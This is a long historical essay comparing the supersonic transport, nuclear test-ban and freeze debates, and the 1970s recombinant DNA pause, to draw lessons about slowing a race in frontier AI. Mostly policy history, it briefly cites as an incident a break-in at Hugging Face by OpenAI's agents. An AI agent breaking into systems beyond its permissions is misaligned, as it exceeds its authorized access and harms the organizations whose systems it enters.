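Some of the critics' best arguments came from the administration. Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969, both unfavorable. In one, a panel of officials calculated that the plane would worsen the balance of payments. In the other, technical experts led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending the program. Nixon kept Garwin's report secret and went ahead with the program. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had privately opposed the plane but then defended it, telling a congressman, "I am a soldier."

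Pelly also argued that canceling the contracts would cost $178 million, so for only $300 million more the country could have two finished prototypes. His arithmetic was right, but the prototypes would be worth the money only if airlines later bought the plane, and production would cost far more. Supporters did bring up the Soviet Union. In 1971 a pro-SST group ran advertisements saying the Tu-144 was about to enter commercial service, when it was still several years away.

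### Noise, money and the ozone layer

In 1964 the FAA tested how people would react to sonic booms by flying supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City eight times a day for five months. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster. The booms were also weaker than those Boeing's plane would have made. Polls like this can mislead, because most people may be willing to put up with something that a minority is angry enough to stop.

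In March 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist in the Boston area, and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which grew to about 4,000 members. Shurcliff ran it from home in his spare time. He sent about 200 newspapers press releases and maps of the areas that would hear regular booms, and he wrote a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies.

Garwin testified in 1970 that the plane would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once. He was comparing its 125 units of perceived noise with the 108 that the rules allowed a new jumbo jet. Every 10 units means ten times the sound energy, so a gap of 17 units means about 50 times as much. Laurence Moss, an engineer who organized a coalition against the plane, told Congress that it would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a 747. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman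 to John Kenneth Galbraith, opposed it on economic grounds.

Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, testified in May 1970 that water vapor from 500 supersonic planes could warm the earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that shields it from ultraviolet radiation. Primack and von Hippel reported a few years later that water vapor looked less dangerous than Train had thought and nitrogen oxides more so. In 1971 the danger was uncertain, but nobody could call it a fringe worry because a senior administration official had raised it.

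### How Congress turned

Until 1969, Congress approved money for the plane by large margins. Washington State's two senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, controlled committees that allocated billions of dollars, so they could reward their supporters. Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat who had opposed the plane for years, usually had about 19 votes on his side. Then environmental groups made the plane an issue in the 1970 elections.

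| Date | Chamber | For the plane | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1970 | House | 176 | 172 |
| December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 |
| March 18, 1971 | House | 204 | 215 |
| March 24, 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 |
| May 19, 1971 | Senate, on reviving the program | 37 | 58 |

In March, the House voted to remove $134 million for the prototypes, according to *SST I* (1971), a record of the vote by the environmental group LCV. The Senate rejected an amendment to restore the money, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* (1971). Nixon lobbied hard before the Senate vote. Time's *How the SST Died* reports that he wrote to Senator Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, a fellow Republican, that he was rescinding an order to close a naval shipyard on her state's border. She showed the letter to reporters and voted against restoring the money. Time counted 17 Republican senators and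 almost half the House Republicans against him.

The evidence about public opinion is mostly indirect. Senator Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat and a friend of Jackson's, had voted for the plane but switched, saying his mail had run heavily against it. A Magnuson aide explained that trading votes and twisting arms works when an issue isn't very big, but not when the whole country is watching. Race rhetoric, backed by the usual bargaining among senators, protected the SST while few voters cared about it and stopped working once many did. This may be the most useful lesson for AI, which ranks low among voters' concerns.

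### What became of Concorde and the Tu-144

Concorde began scheduled flights in January 1976 and made its last commercial flight in October 2003. Its makers built 20. American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde* notes that only British Airways and Air France agreed to buy any, and that both were state-owned and had no choice. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* conservatively estimates the development costs at $3.5 billion. The Tu-144 first flew two months before Concorde, apparently with help from stolen Concorde blueprints. A Tu-144 crashed at the 1973 Paris Air Show, and the plane carried passengers for only about seven months, in 1977 and 1978.

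Cancellation probably saved the United States from similar losses, but members of Congress could not have known how badly Concorde would do. Oil prices rose sharply less than three years after the vote, which hurt a plane that burned so much fuel. American regulators added to the losses by banning civil sonic booms over land, which kept Concorde off the routes between New York and California. It is fairer to judge members by what they knew in March 1971. The government's own reviews had found the American plane loud and probably uneconomic, and Boeing had missed the goals Kennedy set. Those were good enough reasons to stop funding it, even if Concorde had later made a profit.

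Judging the case by its outcome would also make it too reassuring about AI. Concorde's losses mean the prize in this race was small. Someone who thinks leading in AI would be worth trillions of dollars, or would decide a war, can agree that Congress was right about the SST and still want to race.

### Why the race argument lost, and what carries over to AI

Horwitch argues that foreign competition protected the program from its critics, but that this protection failed because Americans' attitudes toward technology and government programs were changing. The Vietnam War and the environmental movement made voters less willing to trust official claims about national greatness. These changes explain when the protection failed, but the SST was also an easier target than frontier AI would be.

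Senators could see on a map which suburbs would hear the airliner's engines, and taxpayers could see how much they were paying for it. The worst dangers of AI haven't happened yet and can't be placed on a map. People may react more strongly to actual incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but a single incident is far less intrusive than eight sonic booms a day.

Public funding made the plane especially vulnerable. The House and Senate both had to approve the money, so a majority in either chamber could threaten the program, and Nixon couldn't veto a refusal to spend. By contrast, either chamber can block a law to slow AI, and the president can veto it. Congress never banned the SST, but Boeing could not find enough private investors willing to take the risk of building it. AI companies have had no such difficulty raising private money, so Congress could not stop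 them merely by ending a subsidy, though it could withhold government contracts from companies that refuse to slow down.

The airliner's military stakes were low because the armed forces already had supersonic aircraft. Halaby's warning about depending on foreign military suppliers persuaded few people for long. Frontier AI has military and intelligence uses, so officials can more plausibly present a delay as a danger to the country. The nuclear cases, where the military stakes were higher still, are a harder test of whether a democracy will hold back.

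The main rivals were also allies, and coming second did not look disastrous. The two financiers who advised Kennedy and Johnson thought a better American plane could still win most of the market even if it arrived two or three years after Concorde. Eads pointed out that Congress had been asked to pay for an airliner because of a British rival once before, just after the Second World War, when Britain was developing a commercial jet, the Comet. The Comet proved expensive to run and repeatedly broke up in flight, and American companies went on to dominate the market. This part of the case applies fairly well to competition over AI between Europe and the United States. It applies to China only if a lead in AI is as temporary as the Comet's and Americans would find a Chinese lead as tolerable as a British one.

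## Nuclear weapons: the hydrogen bomb, the test ban and the freeze

The argument for racing was much stronger for nuclear weapons than for supersonic airliners, because falling behind the Soviet Union could have meant losing a war, while coming second with an airliner would have embarrassed the United States and hurt Boeing. American leaders still seriously considered holding back on three occasions. In 1950 President Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy agreed with Moscow to ban all but underground nuclear tests. In the early 1980s President Reagan rejected a freeze on both countries' arsenals that about seven in ten Americans supported.

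### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons program, then had to advise Truman on whether to start a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bomb. The commission consulted a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

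The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. No member endorsed the crash program. The bomb's power had no limit except what a plane could carry, and using it would mean killing huge numbers of civilians. The committee also saw no way to tell whether a design would work without building and exploding one, so the country couldn't study the question for a few years and decide later.

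The members disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviets. Six, including Oppenheimer and Lee DuBridge, wanted the United States to pledge never to build the bomb, whatever the Soviets did. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to make the pledge conditional on the Soviet response and have the president invite other countries to join it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States would probably detect another country's test.

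The six argued that even if the Russians might build the bomb anyway, American work on it would not deter them. If the Russians ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. This reply depended on having that stock, and the committee also recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and stepping up work on battlefield atomic weapons. The scientists wanted to give up one weapon while continuing to compete.

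According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, were certain that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb and argued that the United States should build one first. They also feared that holding back would look like weakness. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed Truman for a crash program. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman's complaint that the military was blitzing him into it, but concludes that he had little doubt about his decision. When he met his advisers in January 1950, he asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, and they said yes.

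On January 31 Truman ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible, in a letter reproduced in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). The New York Review of Books recounts that he told the public only that the commission would "continue its work", then secretly ordered an all-out effort in March. Here the race argument had to persuade only Truman and a few of his advisers.

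Gallup asked the public about the hydrogen bomb shortly before and shortly after Truman announced that the United States would develop it. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a thesis that reviews more than 500 polls on nuclear weapons and foreign policy, reports that 49% had wanted to try again for an agreement with Russia to control the atomic bomb before trying to make a hydrogen bomb. After the announcement, 69% wanted to try again for an agreement to control both weapons. Graham treats the 20-point rise as a reaction to the announcement, but the change in wording may explain much of it. In the earlier question, negotiating meant delaying the American hydrogen bomb. When Gallup asked the later one, Truman had already decided to go ahead, so talks would not delay it. Perhaps a fifth of Americans wanted talks only if they would not delay the bomb.

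The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, urged Truman to postpone the test and offer Moscow a mutual ban on such explosions. Graham writes that Truman refused because the weather would have turned a short postponement into a six-month delay. Nine months after the American test, the Soviets tested a bomb that used some hydrogen fuel.

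In Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, who had worked on the weapon, judged the committee's opposition to the program basically correct. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as either a trick or stupidity, and carried on. His account makes it very unlikely that a unilateral promise would have stopped the Soviet program, but it does not refute the committee's claim that America's atomic bombs would have kept the country safe in the meantime.

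### Almost three years without tests

In March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. The explosion was equivalent to about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The test set off protests around the world, but 71% of Americans told Gallup the next month that the remaining tests should go ahead.

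A year later the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) asked Americans two questions whose answers explain most of what followed. When it asked whether the United States should stop its hydrogen bomb tests, 15% said yes and 80% said no. It then asked the 80% whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to stop. Of these, 62% said yes, which is 50% of the whole sample. In total, 65% would have stopped the tests either alone or by agreement, and 27% would not have stopped them at all.

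Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, campaigned against hydrogen bomb tests, stressing the danger of fallout. President Eisenhower attacked the idea as a unilateral concession and won easily. Graham thinks Stevenson badly misread the public because he failed to make clear that the Soviets would have to stop too. Eisenhower would probably have won anyway, but he understood the result better than Stevenson's supporters did, and did not take it as a vote against an agreement with Moscow.

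The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its tests. In August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviets and British did the same, and the three governments began negotiating a permanent ban on October 31, after each had hurried through some final tests. A senator explained in the 1963 debate reprinted in CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the moratorium was only an exchange of intentions. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but it did not.

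Americans got used to the halt in nuclear testing. In a March 1960 poll in Minnesota, 51% thought it would be a poor idea for the United States to resume testing that year, and 28% thought it would be a good one. By the summer of 1961, the test-ban talks had made little progress, and a majority of Americans wanted to resume testing.

On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a series of about 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days. It must have been preparing for months, which gave people who distrusted Moscow their best evidence. Kennedy resumed underground testing two weeks later, and 89% of Minnesotans approved. He resumed atmospheric testing the following spring. Still, the halt had lasted 34 months without a treaty or inspectors, even though military leaders in both countries wanted to end it.

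### Why the treaty left out underground tests

A nuclear explosion in the open air releases radioactive debris that winds carry across borders, so other countries can collect it without entering the country that tested the bomb. American planes detected the first Soviet bomb this way. An underground explosion leaves most of its debris in the rock, and from far away it is detectable mainly as a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake.

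Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) American scientists soon decided from new data that underground tests were harder to identify, a conclusion that Burr and Montford say was mistaken. Washington therefore insisted on sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. It first wanted about 20 inspections a year and later thought eight to ten would be enough. Kennedy was prepared to consider five or six, but the Soviets never offered more than about three. The governments were close to agreeing on numbers, but they had not settled how inspections would work.

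The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the inspectors spies. In his memoirs he wrote that he also opposed inspections because the inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position." American politicians had told voters for years that the Soviet Union was in a strong one.

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Democrats accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap". Eisenhower doubted that there was one and was best placed to correct the mistake, but he could not publish much of his evidence because it came from secret U-2 spy flights. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. By September 1961 satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States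 had, but Kennedy had already asked Congress for more missiles. This is the clearest case of race rhetoric based on a factual mistake.

Leaving out underground tests avoided the dispute over inspection, because each side could monitor all other tests from outside the other's territory. The compromise also suited the Senate, where, according to Graham, a private count in the spring of 1963 put a ban on all tests ten votes short of the required two-thirds.

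### Kennedy's speech, the treaty and the Senate vote

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more eager for an agreement. In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude toward the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. Negotiators in Moscow needed only 12 days to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on August 5.

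Kennedy defended the treaty on national security grounds. He said a limited ban was safer for the United States than an unlimited arms race and would make it harder for more countries to get nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told officials that the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April that only energetic testing in all environments could preserve American superiority. They accepted the treaty after Kennedy promised to continue underground tests, stay ready to resume atmospheric ones and improve monitoring. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on September 24.

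| Date | Pollster | Question | For a halt or treaty | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1955 | NORC | Should the U.S. stop its hydrogen bomb tests? | 15% | 80% |
| April 1957 | Gallup | Should the U.S. agree to stop if all other nations, including Russia, do? | 64% | 28% |
| April 1958 | Gallup | Should the U.S. stop testing nuclear weapons? | 28% | 60% |
| July 1963 | Harris | Test-ban agreement with the Russians | 73% | 17% |
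| August 1963 | Gallup | Should the Senate approve the treaty? | 61% | 18% |

The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers reprints the wording of the two Gallup polls from the 1950s. Gallup took them a year apart, and Sputnik was launched in between. But the gap between their results is probably mostly due to the wording, because NORC found a similar gap within a single group of people in 1955. The Soviets had just announced their own halt when Gallup asked the 1958 question. Either many people did not believe Moscow or the question did not remind them of the halt.

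Harris (1963) found in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* that 47% supported a ban unconditionally, while 26% attached conditions, mostly that Russia keep its word or allow inspections. In the same poll, 82% approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing after the Soviets did, and 45% gave staying ahead of Russia as their reason. Many people must have wanted both to stay ahead of Russia and for the two countries to stop testing, just as Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment wanted both military AI investment and cooperation with China.

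Graham argues that polls like these helped the treaty pass, because senators who usually opposed Kennedy on military matters saw nothing to gain from fighting it. That is plausible, but the Chiefs' support came at the same time, and the polls alone might not have been enough. The treaty did not require much of a slowdown either. Burr and Montford note that it sharply reduced fallout but made underground tests routine, so both superpowers went on developing new weapons. Kennedy won because he could tell skeptics that the country would keep its lead under the treaty. Supporters of a real AI slowdown could not honestly say that unless China slowed down too.

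### Why France refused

France, a democracy and an American ally, did not sign the test ban treaty. It had tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960 and never joined the testing moratorium. According to the 1963 Senate debate, Moscow warned that French tests might lead it to resume its own, though the Soviets may only have been using the tests as an excuse.

President Charles de Gaulle wanted nuclear weapons that France could use without American permission, because he doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 alone. France had held only a handful and had no hydrogen bomb. In July 1963 de Gaulle said that the test ban treaty would leave the superpowers' arsenals untouched and would not stop France from acquiring weapons of the same kind. Kennedy offered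 to discuss nuclear help that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle declined.

Britain was also a democratic ally with its own nuclear weapons, and it had pushed for the treaty. But it already had the hydrogen bomb, shared weapons designs with the Americans and could test underground in Nevada. Britain and France had similar political values, but France had more to lose by stopping. A ban that freezes everyone's position is hardest on a country that is still catching up, even a friendly one. France tested hydrogen bombs in the Pacific from 1968 and continued atmospheric tests until 1974, by which time two other democracies, Australia and New Zealand, had taken it to the International Court of Justice.

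China also refused to sign and tested its first bomb in 1964. The treaty survived both refusals, probably because neither country could quickly catch up with the superpowers. A coordinated slowdown can therefore work without every country, but only if the countries outside it are far behind.

### The freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and check each other's compliance. Peace groups adopted this freeze as their common aim at a conference in Washington in March 1981. Within two years the campaign was active in every state and two-thirds of congressional districts, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*. On June 12, 1982, about 750,000 people marched to a rally for disarmament in New York's Central Park. Macmillan's *Calling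 to Halt* describes it as the largest protest in American history at the time.

Wisconsin voters approved a freeze resolution in September 1982 with 76% of the vote. In November, voters in eight more states approved one, including California with 52%, while Arizona voters rejected one. The resolutions asked the federal government to seek a mutual freeze but were not binding.

The House of Representatives defeated a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. In May 1983, after Democrats had gained seats, it passed one by 278 votes to 149, but only with a provision that the freeze could lapse if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month the House voted to release money for the new MX missile, and some members who had voted for the freeze supported the release. The Senate rejected the freeze in October by 58 votes to 40.

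The Reagan administration's main objection to a freeze was that the Soviets were ahead. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that agreeing to one at that point would invite a nuclear attack. Reagan also argued that the Soviets would have no reason to reduce their arsenal if the United States stopped building, and that they could cheat. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) added that Americans had consistently opposed agreements that left the country inferior or relied on the Soviets to police themselves.

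Campaigners replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal and that each side could already destroy the other many times over. The Texas Observer (1982) responded to the worry about cheating by pointing out that American intelligence had very detailed information about Soviet weapons factories and could check much of a freeze. This argument was good for missile tests and new launch sites, which satellites and radar could see, but weaker for warhead production, which takes place indoors. The FAS, a scientists' group that endorsed the freeze, expected Reagan to ask Moscow for one-sided cuts before serious negotiations, which would have been a poor way to get an agreement.

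Both sides could quote a New York Times/CBS poll. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982), 72% supported a freeze at existing levels, but only 30% would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength. People could consistently favor a mutual freeze and oppose one that favored the Soviets, because the latter's effects would be close to those of a unilateral freeze. But the second question was premised on a Soviet advantage, and Weinberger and the campaigners disagreed about whether a freeze would produce one. Opponents could therefore win over supporters of a mutual freeze by persuading them that this one would not really be mutual.

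Reagan also attacked the campaign's leaders as dupes of foreign Communists. TIME called the charge totally unsupported, but its own poll found that 39% of Americans agreed with it. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Many freeze supporters must have voted for Reagan anyway because they cared more about other issues, and voters who want AI rules may do the same.

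### What moved opinion

Fear of fallout explains little of American opinion on nuclear testing, although historians often credit it for the test ban. In April 1957, 52% of Americans saw a real danger in fallout, yet a majority usually supported continued testing. Graham finds that in polls from 1958 to 1963 only about 10% to 20% gave fallout as their reason for wanting to end tests or sign a treaty. Fallout mattered more because it mobilized scientists, alarmed foreign governments and probably helped persuade Eisenhower to negotiate. His officials worried that refusing to stop testing made the country look warlike abroad.

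Leaders influenced educated people more than the general public. Until 1957, college-educated Americans supported testing more than others did and a ban less. After Eisenhower began speaking for a ban, they became its strongest supporters. Most other Americans already supported a mutual ban. Leaders had more influence over whether people thought a proposal was mutual, as when Eisenhower called Stevenson's plan unilateral.

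Many Americans supported limits on nuclear weapons even though they distrusted the Soviet Union. In an April 1957 Minnesota poll, 87% thought they could not count on Russia to halt its tests if the United States did. That same month, 64% of Americans told Gallup they would join a halt by all nations. In March 1982, only 17% trusted the Soviets to keep a nuclear agreement and 66% did not, but most Americans still favored the freeze a few months later. The distrust of China in American polls today therefore need not prevent support for an agreement with it. Without a way to check compliance, though, opponents of the nuclear agreements could always argue that the United States would end up halting alone, and officials and senators took that argument more seriously than the public did.

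Reciprocity made the most difference to public support for a halt. The best evidence is NORC's 1955 survey, which asked the same people about a unilateral halt and then about a halt by agreement. Hearing about an agreement right after opposing a unilateral halt may have encouraged some to look for a middle position, but the 50-point shift is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

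## The pause in genetic engineering research, 1974 to 1978

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain genetic experiments, and apparently everyone complied. As with the halt in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, no treaty or inspectors enforced the pause. But scientists started this one, and they feared an accident in their own laboratories more than anything a foreign rival might do.

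The scientists who called for the pause were worried about recombinant DNA, which is made by cutting DNA out of one organism and joining it to DNA from another. A bacterium that takes in the new DNA copies it every time it divides, and may start making whatever the foreign genes code for.

### What stopped, and how anyone knew

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg gave up that part of the plan a few months later. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found an easy way to splice genes, so many laboratories would soon be able to do such experiments. Biologists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy gave the task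 to Berg.

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers or found ways to contain them. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues asked scientists only to think carefully before splicing animal DNA into bacteria, and most genetics research continued. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated any danger and that waiting would delay or even end some worthwhile work.

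The deferral lasted seven months. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. This is probably close to true, though nobody was checking. Biologists get credit for experiments by publishing them, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal it or give up the credit. Boyer and Cohen signed the letter even though they were ahead of everyone else in the technique.

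Some governments could also enforce the pause. France's research agency did so in the summer of 1974 through its reviews of grants, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

European biologists suspected that the pause would help the Americans. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled a colleague complaining of a "closed shop", in which the Americans would go on exploring their early results while discouraging everyone else from taking up the technique (quoted in Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). Babic made a similar complaint about Amodei's call to slow AI. The Europeans paused anyway, probably because the requested pause was narrow and short and the Americans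 were stopping too. Berg also gave them a say. He told one European scientist that he "desperately" needed more organizers from outside the United States, and Sydney Brenner, a biologist at Cambridge, joined the committee planning an international conference.

### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from 12 countries outside the United States, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. On the last morning, a large majority approved a line that Brenner proposed: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people voted against the final statement, according to Fredrickson. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to resume work without strict rules.

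The conference replaced the deferral with containment. Potentially more dangerous experiments required more secure laboratories, and scientists were to use weakened bacteria and viruses that would die outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal money.

In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines that sorted experiments into levels of laboratory security, the highest being P4. The United States had so few P4 laboratories that requiring one often amounted to a ban. The pause on some work with animal viruses therefore lasted until the NIH loosened its guidelines in December 1978.

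In Britain, a government working party published its recommendations in the summer of 1976, and a new Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group then judged experiments case by case. Its members included scientists, laboratory workers and representatives of the public. Britain required more secure laboratories than the NIH did but had less detailed rules about weakened organisms. Neither country needed new legislation to start its system.

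### The fight in Congress

When the biologists admitted that their work might be dangerous, they also invited others to regulate it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got Harvard and MIT to stop their P3 experiments, which required the second-strictest level of containment, while eight citizens studied the risks. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something "such as a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. Time's *Doomsday* reports that in February 1977 the council let the work resume under standards only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

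The NIH guidelines covered federally funded research but not research that companies funded themselves. In the spring of 1977, many researchers therefore asked Congress for uniform national rules that would also cover industry, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. But they disliked Senator Edward Kennedy's bill. It would have created an 11-member commission, including six members who weren't biologists, and the commission would have licensed research facilities, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The bill also lacked a strong clause to override local rules, so cities and states could have set stricter ones.

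Representative Paul Rogers, a Florida Democrat, sponsored the main House bill. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support when an amendment weakened the federal standards, and that a House chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill. The committee eventually approved a version by Rogers with a strong clause overriding state rules. As with AI in 2025, people who would have to follow the rules cared a great deal about whether Washington would overrule the states.

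The scientists had a better argument than most lobbyists because the evidence had changed. Experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Sullivan found in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the people who had first raised the alarm were now working to block Kennedy's strictest provisions.

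Opponents also argued that strict rules would send research abroad. The best-documented use of this argument came at NIH hearings on the guidelines in December 1977. John Tooze, a British scientist and the executive secretary of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, said that Europeans were already doing experiments that the American rules prevented, as The New York Times reported. For example, a Swedish and a French scientist were using pieces of a virus's DNA in a P3 laboratory in France, when the NIH would have required the stricter P4 level.

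In September 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard went to Porton Down, a British government laboratory, to try to clone the human insulin gene because the laboratory had a P4 facility. The rules did move some research abroad, but Gilbert's team went for a more secure laboratory, not to escape regulation. There is much less evidence that an industry was about to leave, since the industry barely existed. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies based on gene splicing, only in 1976.

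No bill became law. Kennedy dropped his in the fall of 1977, and the full House never passed the one that Rogers had steered through committee. The bills most likely failed because the danger looked smaller every month and the existing guidelines seemed to be working. Disagreement over local rules also made it harder to unite behind a bill. Fear of foreign competition helped the opponents, but they would probably have won without it.

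### How the rules came down together

Competition influenced the guidelines more than it influenced Congress. Weissmann and other European biologists wanted the same rules on both sides of the Atlantic so that neither side would fall behind, and each used the other's rules as a reason to relax its own.

| Date | Step | Foreign example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1976 | EMBO's advisory committee recommends the American guidelines for Western Europe, except Britain | The NIH's draft |
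| December 1977 | The NIH holds hearings on loosening its guidelines | French draft rules and European experiments |
| December 1978 | The NIH issues looser guidelines | Advice from a workshop held jointly with EMBO |
| 1979–1980 | EMBO's committee backs looser rules in France and Switzerland | The revised American guidelines |

In 1976 EMBO's committee said that rules should be no stricter than the American guidelines. Days later Weissmann wrote to the NIH that EMBO would consider any further tightening unjustified by the evidence. The science journalist Nicholas Wade described this influence as a kind of veto power. The committee later warned that stricter rules would put European molecular biologists "at a disadvantage", and it advised West Germany and Denmark against new laws.

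Cassata and de Chadarevian emphasize this political pressure, but the safety evidence also supported relaxing the rules. EMBO sponsored a test that put the DNA of a mouse virus into other DNA and measured how well the result infected mouse cells. No combination was as infectious as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. The committee did not have those results until 1980, after the NIH had loosened its guidelines on the advice of virologists. Scientists on both continents were under pressure to relax the rules before all the test results were in. Relaxing them turned out to be right, but the same pressure would have existed if the experiments had been dangerous.

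In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines set the research back by two or three years at most. Walters served on the NIH's advisory committee and admired it, so he had some reason to understate the delay. But a delay of that length, shared by all the leading countries, evidently did little harm to any of them.

### The Soviet weapons program

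Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference. On the last day their spokesman, A. A. Bayev, said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. At the time, the Soviet government was already planning to use recombinant DNA to make weapons.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that a secret Soviet order in 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and called for a new organization, Biopreparat. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union then ran the world's largest biological weapons program for about 20 years. The first defector from Biopreparat reached the West in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

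The organizers of Asilomar had kept weapons off the agenda. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that one working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use. The final statement mentioned only a class of experiments that nobody should do with existing containment. A stronger statement would hardly have stopped the Soviet weapons program, which was already violating a treaty. It's unclear whether the Soviet delegates knew about the program, since the government kept it secret even from most of its own officials.

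The program began partly because of race rhetoric inside the Soviet Union. Soviet biology was far behind, and Zilinskas argues that scientists "played the military card" to get money for genetic engineering. The most influential was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969 and had its stocks destroyed, but the security police told scientists in the Soviet program that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union had to do the same.

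The United States had helped make the story believable. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the United States ran a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret program. Such deception is especially harmful in a trust dilemma because it gives the rival a reason to race against a competitor that has stopped.

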